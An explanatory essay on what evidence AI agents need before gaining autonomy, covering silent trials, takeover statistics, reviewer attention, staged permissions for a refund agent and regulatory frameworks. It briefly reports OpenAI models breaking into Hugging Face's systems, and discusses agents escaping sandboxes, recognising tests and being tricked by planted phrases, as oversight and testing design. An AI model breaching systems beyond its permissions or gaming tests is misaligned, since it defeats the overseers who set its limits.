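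Most drops in performance are smaller. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models for predicting laboratory results generally scored several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records. One possible reason is that some data in the research database was not available when the models made their predictions. The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of AI agents that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Its accuracy score for current side effects was 0.92 out of 1 on past notes and 0.72 over three months of silent use. The second score covered more kinds of label, which may explain part of the drop.

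A silent trial also needs a reliable record of the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was true of the patients. Even when outputs are checked, the reference answers can be unreliable. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the patient eventually had surgery for it, so the model was scored as correct for predicting an operation even if the operation was unnecessary.

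Shadow mode is most informative when the system makes a single judgement, such as whether a kidney is blocked. A surgical robot in shadow mode can propose its next movement, but the surgeon makes the real one, so the robot never has to continue from its own mistake. Similarly, a company can compare a refund agent's proposals with an employee's decisions, but it cannot see how a customer would have answered the agent's questions.

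### What 20 takeovers can mean

Suppose surgeons supervise a robot through 1,000 operations. They take over in 20 of them, and one patient suffers harm in an operation without a takeover. If no takeover was necessary, the robot would have harmed one patient in 1,000 on its own. If every takeover prevented a harm, it would have harmed 21. In general,

expected harms without a supervisor = h + q₁ + q₂ + … + q₂₀,

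where h is the number of harms the robot caused despite supervision and each q is the probability that one of the 20 operations would have ended in harm if the surgeon had not stepped in.

Reviewing each takeover narrows the range. For example, a panel of surgeons might watch the videos and agree that the robot was merely slow in 12 cases and about to cut the wrong structure in three, but fail to agree on the other five.

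| What the record contains | Harms per 1,000 operations without a supervisor |
|---|---|
| 20 takeovers, none necessary | 1 |
| 20 takeovers, all of which prevented harm | 21 |
| 12 needless takeovers, 3 necessary, 5 unclear | 4 to 9 |
| The same, but the surgeon caused the one recorded harm | 3 to 8 |
| As in the third row, plus 10 operations in which the surgeon helped without recording a takeover | 4 to 19 |

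The possibilities in the last two rows are the hardest to rule out. A surgeon who nudges the tissue so that the clip lands in the right place has corrected the robot's error, but the log will show a clean operation. A surgeon may also cause an injury by pulling at the wrong moment. If an injury is discovered only after the record closes, every figure in the table is too low.

Chance widens the range further. If the true count in these 1,000 operations was four, the 95% interval for the long-run rate is about 1 to 10 per 1,000, and if it was nine, about 4 to 17.

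### Replaying takeovers

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. To estimate what would have happened without each takeover, Waymo restarted the same version of its software from the moment before the operator stepped in and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced that path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved, then checked again for contact.

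The cars had 18 real contacts, and replaying the takeovers in simulation added 29 more, for a total of 47. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies that there were over 29,000 takeovers, many of them routine. Counting each one as a prevented collision would have inflated the total more than 600-fold, but ignoring takeovers would have missed the 29 simulated contacts, which included five of the eight most serious.

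Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Waymo's models of other road users are proprietary, and each gives only one response to a situation, although a driver who reacted more slowly than the modelled one might have crashed instead of stopping in time. Replay would be even harder in surgery, because it would require simulating living tissue. It is easier for AI agents, since a developer can often copy the files and messages as they stood before the intervention and let the agent continue in isolation.

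A safety driver's takeover can itself cause a collision. In 2018, a car began to move into the lane of a Waymo vehicle in Mountain View, California. Waymo's collision report (2018) states that the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes. The vehicle collided with a motorcycle that was overtaking on that side, and the rider reported injuries. Digital Trends quotes John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, as saying that the company's simulation showed the software would have slowed and avoided a collision. Waymo had an interest in that conclusion, but if it was right, the supervised record includes an injury that the car would not have caused unsupervised.

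Remote supervisors make mistakes too. Electrek (2026) reports three crashes of Tesla robotaxis while a remote operator was driving. In two of them, the operator had taken over because the car needed help. One car then hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators step in, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky their help is.

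### Why California stopped counting takeovers

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report takeovers, known as disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) published figures for more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. In April 2026, the department adopted new rules that drop the requirement. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

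*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios, which failed in many cases because the reports lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened. A raw count of takeovers can also mostly measure something other than danger. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from cars with driver assistance and had 6,206 left after removing planned turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases. Counting takeovers also gives a company a reason to tell its test drivers to step in less often, which improves its record but makes the tests more dangerous.

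California now asks for reports only when a test driver takes over because the driving system has malfunctioned or degraded. This removes most of the noise but could also remove important cases. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over. If a test driver had prevented a similar mistake, the company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and not reported the takeover. Requiring companies to replay takeovers and publish the results would cost them more, but it would keep such cases in the record.

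### How closely people watch

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to intervene. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driving assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the car came within fewer seconds of a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The median time for the danger to pass was about 2.1 seconds, and in roughly a quarter of cases it had not passed within five. Most of these drivers had chosen to step in, so they had already seen the problem. Earlier research that Wang and Zhou cite found that drivers asked to take over in a non-urgent situation needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, which is longer than a surgical robot can take to close its jaws on the wrong duct.

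Supervisors who approve each step in advance have more time to review it, but may not use that time. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the 97% does not prove carelessness.

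To measure attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, though they knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automatic check. Even so, so few testers rejected the command that a developer should not assume people have reviewed the requests they approve.

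When reviewers catch few dangerous commands, the rejections in a log greatly undercount the dangerous commands the agent proposed. If reviewers catch 13.6% of them and the log shows three rejected, the agent probably proposed about 22, and the reviewers let about 19 through. Someone who saw only the three rejections might conclude that supervision was working.

Experienced users tend to approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but a user who has stopped approving steps can object only by interrupting, so some increase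 would happen even without closer monitoring. Interruptions are also a poor measure of danger, since users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

People can also lean on a system's suggestions when their job is to check them. Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff review notes with and without an AI system's help. With help, they worked 43.5% faster, and more of their answers were completely correct. Agreement between reviewers on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their accuracy in grading severity did not detectably improve. The most likely explanation is that they agreed more partly because they had accepted the same suggestions. A hospital would be overconfident if it asked two people to check the system's work and treated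 their agreement as independent confirmation.

### When supervision can make up for thin evidence

A supervisor lowers the risk of a trial by the share of failures that he or she stops before they do harm. If the system fails in a fraction f of cases and the supervisor stops a fraction s of those failures, the rate of harm is

f × (1 − s).

Thirty trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate f. If a supervisor stops 95% of failures, harm would occur in at most about 0.5% of cases. If the supervisor stops only 13.6%, that limit is about 8%, only slightly lower than with no supervision.

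The value of s therefore needs separate evidence. A team can plant failures on a phantom, where a missed failure hurts nobody, and count how many the surgeon stops. If the surgeon stops 59 in a row, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the surgeon stops at least 95% of failures of that kind. The test should include the transfer of control, which went wrong in one of the four live rabbits. It should also take place late in a long session, when attention is likely to be worst.

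Deploying a system on little evidence is easiest to justify when the supervisor has time to notice a failure and the power to stop it, and when someone can reverse the effects. A robot that pauses for approval before each stitch comes close to meeting these conditions, because the surgeon can inspect the needle's position and usually remove a bad stitch. Nobody can undo a cut to a duct, and a surgeon watching the robot would reach the stop button too late, so the surgeon would have to confirm the target before the blades close. A coding agent that works on a copy of a company's files can start on little evidence if someone checks the changes before they replace the originals. It needs more evidence before it gets access to the live database, because stopping it does not restore deleted records or recall leaked ones.

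Companies can also reserve human review for the actions that need it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. A person who reviewed only those would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, so a company would have to check that its filter catches the irreversible ones. An agent that works overnight has no supervisor, so the evidence for it has to meet the standard for unsupervised use from the first night.

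## What evidence should an AI agent need before each increase in autonomy?

Before a company lets an agent act without approval, it has to decide how often the agent may be wrong. It needs that limit to work out how many cases to test and at what stage.

### Setting the tolerated failure rate

Take an agent that decides refund requests for an online shop. Let N be the number of requests a year and p the rate of harmful errors, such as paying the wrong person or refusing someone who is entitled to a refund. The shop undoes a share u of the errors at a cost of r each, and loses h on each of the rest. Its expected loss per year is

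N × p × [(1 − u)h + ur].

If the shop can accept a loss of L a year, the highest error rate it can tolerate is

p = L / (N × [(1 − u)h + ur]).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop receives 180,000 requests a year, about 500 a day, and can accept a loss of $9,000 a year from errors. If it undoes half the errors for $10 each and loses $90 on each of the others, an error costs $50 on average, so the shop can tolerate one error in 1,000 requests. The last column below uses the rule that n cases without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

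| Situation | Average loss per error | Tolerated rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop as described | $50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Nobody can undo an error | $90 | 1 in 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Ten times as many requests, same accepted loss | $50 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Only ten requests a day, each for $5,000, with no way to undo an error | $5,000 | About 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |

A shop ten times as large could probably accept ten times the loss, so its tolerated rate would stay at one in 1,000. The number of cases matters more when even one failure would be a disaster. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of erasing the customer database and its backups, the chance of losing them within the year is almost 10%.

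The FDA considers similar factors in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper places each software function on a grid by how independently it acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

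The tolerated rate also depends on what would happen without the agent. If the shop's employees make harmful errors on two requests in 1,000, an agent that makes one in 1,000 would halve the rate. If the employees make one in 2,000, the same agent would double it, and the shop would save on wages while more of its customers were harmed. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a doctor's unaided judgement, a delayed appointment with a specialist or nothing. A tool that is worse than a specialist could still help a patient who has no access to one.

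The FDA also suggests a "median clinician in practice" as a possible comparator. Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how this would fit with legal liability or whether it would satisfy patients. The agent's errors may also affect different people than employees' errors do. If it makes half as many errors as employees overall, but most of them affect customers who write in a second language, the overall error rate won't show this new harm.

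### The cost of waiting

Testing delays the benefits of a system as well as its harms. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a well-known estimate of the deaths such a delay could cause. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths in 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast automated cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how much people drive.

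In one scenario, consumers can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, and sales start in 2040. The cars then save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

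The early cars have an advantage because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait, and because cars learn from driving, so keeping them off the road slows their improvement. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report as finding the same long-term result under a less strict delay, in which regulators wait only until the cars are 75% safer.

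The argument's weakest point is its assumption that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra acknowledges that nobody had an accepted method for this, and she had earlier calculated that showing even a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator who believes a car is 10% safer may therefore release one that is 10% more dangerous. If the car improves quickly, early release might still save lives in the long run, but the people it kills in the meantime have not agreed to that exchange.

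Public reaction could also undo the gain. Kalra says a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right time for release is probably when the technology is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

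For many AI agents, waiting does much less harm. The refund shop receives 3,000 requests in six days. If the agent would make one error per 1,000 requests and employees make two, a six-day delay would mean about three extra errors, costing $150, plus the employees' wages. The agent's developers can also learn from those requests in shadow mode, so the delay need not slow its improvement as it would for a car.

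Early release is easier to justify when the alternative is poor and the need is urgent. A hospital with no stroke specialist at night might reasonably use an agent on weaker evidence than a hospital with one on duty.

### Six stages of permission

An agent can earn permission in stages, each exposing it to something the previous stage lacked. Whoever grants the licence should set the conditions in advance, because a developer who has already paid for a stage has an incentive to explain away the agent's failures in it.

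| Stage | Question it answers | Enter when | Stop when | Repeat after a change in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Can the agent do the task, and what does it do when something goes wrong? | Testers have checked every route out | It gets out or breaks a stated limit | Model, instructions or tools |
| Replay of past real cases | Would it have decided real cases correctly? | It handles planted faults and attacks | Harmful errors exceed the agreed number | Any of the above, or the company's policy |
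| Shadow mode | Can it handle current cases as they arrive? | Reviewers can establish the right answers | Errors exceed the agreed number, or live data differ from the replayed data | Any of the above, or customers or data sources |
| Action with approval | What happens after it acts, and do people catch its mistakes? | Errors are rare enough for reviewers to catch nearly all of them | Reviewers miss too many planted errors, or serious harm occurs | Any of the above, or reviewers, their workload or the approval screen |
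| Unattended action on reversible tasks, within limits | Does it stay reliable when nobody approves its actions? | Its own error rate meets the target, and staff have tested the limits and the undo procedure | Audits find too many errors, or it gets past a limit | Any of the above, or the limits or the undo procedure |
| Wider permission | Does the evidence cover the new actions? | The new actions have been through the earlier stages | Any condition above applies to the new actions | Any of the above |

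An agent doesn't always have to repeat every stage of testing after a change. A new approval screen makes earlier measurements of reviewers' attention unreliable, but it doesn't affect how the agent decides cases in shadow mode. A new tool that lets the agent edit customers' bank details affects nearly all the earlier evidence, including the assessment of what the agent could do if it escaped the isolated environment. A company should list which evidence each kind of change would affect before the first change, when nobody is in a hurry to release it.

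The conditions for restarting an AI system's work matter as much as those for stopping it. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. It also paused some training for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs.

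When OpenAI's new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, and a company should include this when it estimates the savings from unattended use.

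Agents can act faster than people can respond. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that paid ten refunds a second could pay up to 350 in that time, and 18,000 while staff spent 30 minutes investigating an alarm. A company therefore also needs an automatic spending cap.

### A refund agent, from first test to model update

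The shop first runs its agent with a copy of the order database and a fake payment system. Testers add two customers with the same name, an already refunded order, and a message in which a customer tells the agent to pay a different account. They also make the payment system time out after a payment has gone through, because a careless agent will try again and pay twice.

The next test replays 5,000 past requests and compares the agent's decisions with the employees'. At two errors in 1,000, about ten of the employees' decisions are wrong, twice as many as the agent may make, so reviewers check every case where the two disagree. This won't find errors that both made, but it finds faults quickly, before anyone spends time on a full check.

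In shadow mode, reviewers judge 300 of the agent's proposals from scratch and find no harmful errors, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 1%. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. A 1% error rate is ten times too high for unattended use, but low enough for use with approval if employees catch at least nine errors in ten, which keeps the expected rate of harm at or below one in 1,000. The shop checks this by planting 29 wrong proposals among real ones. If the employees catch all 29, the shop can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind.

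The agent now deals with customers, whose answers depend on its questions, and employees approve each payment or refusal. The shop therefore starts a new count, and needs about 3,000 representative cases without a harmful proposal. A harmful proposal counts even if someone corrected it. Somebody other than the approver has to judge each case, because approvers miss errors, and this takes 250 hours in total.

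The 3,000 cases would arrive in six days, but the shop spreads its sample over four weeks to include a sale and the returns that follow it. A figure for the whole year would still need to allow for Christmas. A representative sample also contains few rare cases. If 2% of requests are fraudulent, the sample contains about 60 of them. Even if the agent handles all 60 correctly, the shop can conclude only that it mishandles fewer than about 5% of frauds, so the shop has to test fraud separately.

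An agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. If the shop instead tests about 4,750 cases and allows one error, the evidence is as strong and the agent's chance of passing rises to 92%. The shop must choose between the two rules before it sees any results.

The agent then starts to issue refunds unattended, but only below $200 and only to the original payment method. The shop holds each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. Separate software blocks payments once the daily total reaches one and a half times the normal amount. Requests the agent would refuse still go to an employee, because a customer who gives up after a wrong refusal may never complain.

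Staff audit 100 random decisions a day, which takes one person a full working day. The shop pauses the agent after four harmful errors in 1,000 audited cases rather than after the first, because even an agent exactly at the tolerated rate will make about one. Such an agent has a 2% chance of being paused in any given 1,000 cases, whereas one whose error rate has risen to 1% has a 99% chance. The shop stops the agent at once if a payment gets past a limit.

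After six months, staff have audited 18,000 decisions and found six harmful errors. The 95% upper limit on the agent's error rate is now about 0.066%. The supplier then announces a new version of the underlying model.

The shop does not have to repeat all 250 hours of checking. It keeps the old version in charge, repeats the isolated tests and attacks with the new one, and then runs the new one in shadow mode on 10,000 requests over 20 days. Any harmful error by the new version is either one that the old version makes too or one that only the new version makes. Therefore

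new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of errors that only the new version makes.

Only cases that the two versions decide differently can contribute to the second term. Suppose there are 200 such cases, and reviewers check them in about 17 hours and find no harmful errors by the new version. The upper limit on the second term is then 0.03%, and the total is 0.096%, just within the target. Since each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the shop can be at least 90% confident in the sum. If the reviewers had found two harmful errors, the total would have been about 0.13%, and the shop would have needed more evidence for the new version.

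The calculation assumes that current requests resemble those of the past six months. It also covers only decisions based on the old version's conversations with customers, so the new version still has to act with approval for a period. After that, the shop gives it 5% of requests, then 25%, and keeps the old version ready. If the supplier withdraws the old version before these tests end, employees have to take over the decisions or approve each one.

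The shop receives only ten requests a day for refunds of $5,000, so the 6,000 clean cases it needs would take 600 days to arrive. The supplier will probably have replaced the model several times by then. A person can carefully decide ten requests a day, so the shop has little reason to let the agent pay these refunds on its own.

### Certificates, competency tests and developers' rules

The shop could not use any existing scheme to decide when to let its agent act alone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without a standard way to grade autonomy, rules may treat very different agents alike, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. Three proposals address parts of the problem.

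| | Autonomy certificates | FDA discussion paper | AI developers' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An outside body | The FDA | The developer, with some outside review |
| What they assess | How far the agent acts without its user | A finished medical device in its intended use | Whether a model could contribute to severe or catastrophic harm |
| Tolerated failure rate | None | None yet | None for ordinary tasks |
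| After a change | Renew the certificate | Possibly repeat the tests or seek authorisation | Assess major new models |

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would give it access to the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent never exceeds that level. The body would then run its own private tests. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Any change to these would require renewal, with a faster process for small updates.

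Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's autonomy level. Testers first run the agent without help. If it misses a chosen success threshold, they let a user approve its actions, then advise it, and keep increasing the user's involvement until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

The test measures how much help an agent needs, but not how much harm its failures do. An agent that passes a 95% threshold unaided would get the highest level, even if the other 5% of its refunds went to thieves. Feng and colleagues say that an autonomy case proves how the agent behaves, and that safety needs a separate argument. They also note that an agent needing only a simple approval can be about as risky as one needing none. The refund shop could use a certificate as proof that the agent asks before it pays, but it would still have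 to count the errors.

The FDA's approach is closer to the six stages. It would assess a finished device's competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, first with tests of knowledge and behaviour and then with evidence from practice. Innolitics lists ten elements to test, including resistance to manipulation, consistency over repeated runs and performance for people with different dialects. One of the ten applies to agents and covers whether they plan safely, recognise when a tool has returned an error, and stop for a human before an irreversible action.

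The evidence from practice could come from past patients' data, shadow deployment, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases or a prospective study, which follows new patients. Arnold & Porter note that a prospective study might not be needed for every device. The paper allows simulations and virtual patients in testing, but asks how developers should account for differences between synthetic and real data.

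The FDA's discussion paper leaves the amount of evidence open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't state how much scrutiny each part of its risk grid would receive and proposes no separate framework for agents. The FDA asks whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how developers should derive acceptance criteria for devices whose outputs vary. That question should come first, since a sample size has no meaning until somebody has set a tolerated failure rate. The FDA's paper is a request for comments, which closed in October 2026, and has no legal force.

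Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, strongly favours the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, because monitoring finds failures that nobody could predict. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar flexibility before but has been reluctant to use it. The exchange makes sense for the refund agent, because an audit can find its errors and a payment hold can cancel them. But with software that starts stroke treatment, monitoring would record the harm only after a patient had suffered it.

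AI developers' rules address larger dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars releasing a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use inside the company, and release. Within each stage, an agent's permissions may still range from reading a file to paying a bill.

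Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for a "strong argument" that a model won't contribute to catastrophe, but says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. This flexibility is understandable for risks that nobody has measured, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when an argument has failed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's rules, which don't state a required level of assurance for safeguards.

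The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's July 2026 policy was its ninth version in under three years. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. In February, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds had become harder and more subjective than it would like.

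Some developers want a more demanding argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should be required to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a long-term aim. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. These organisations resemble the outside bodies that Feng and colleagues propose but do not issue licences.

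### Where the comparison with surgery fails

An agent's developer can run thousands of tests more cheaply than any surgical team could, but repeating one case gives much less information than testing many different cases. If a tester runs 100 refund requests 30 times each and the outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs contain about as much information as 194 independent ones. Somebody also has to judge the results, which took 250 hours in the shop's test, so people's time limits the evidence more than computing does.

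Agents change more often than most surgical equipment. A smaller shop with 50 requests a day would need 60 days to collect 3,000 cases. If its supplier replaced the model every two months, the evidence would be out of date as soon as the shop had collected it. The shop could ask the supplier to keep each version available for longer, or share results with other shops that use the same agent, provided their policies and customers are similar. It also needs to know when the model has changed. The FDA asks makers of medical devices how they would detect a supplier's changes to a model, and Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed test every night.

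Surgeons can describe the operation a robot will perform and list the anatomy it may encounter, but nobody can say what a representative sample of cases would be for an agent told to "handle customer problems". The FDA reasons that doctors are licensed without being tested on every situation. But examiners know from long experience what other abilities people who do well on an exam usually have. They have much less experience with AI models, which may pass a hard question and fail an easier one, and may recognise that they are being tested. Until the link between a model's test results and its other abilities is better understood, an agent with an open-ended job should be allowed to take only specified actions on its own and should need approval for the rest.

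Unlike a robot operating on tissue, an agent will face people who look for its weaknesses. Suppose a certain phrase makes the refund agent pay without checking the order, and one customer in 10,000 uses it by accident. The shop would have a 74% chance of seeing no such error in 3,000 cases. If somebody then posts the phrase online and 5% of requests start to contain it, the error rate rises from 0.01% to 5% although the agent hasn't changed. Testing more ordinary cases would be an inefficient way to prevent this. The shop needs testers who try to trick the agent, and a limit on how much money a successful trick can cost.

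Copies of an agent can also fail together. Robots that share a policy have the same weakness, but each operates on one patient at a time, usually with a surgeon present. Suppose a fault in the refund agent appears on one day in 1,000 and makes all 500 of that day's decisions wrong. That averages one error per 1,000 decisions, but a four-week test has a 97% chance of missing the fault, however many cases it includes. The daily cap and the payment hold would limit the damage. Starting a new version on 5% of requests would also help, because a fault specific to that version would make about 25 decisions wrong in a day instead of 500.
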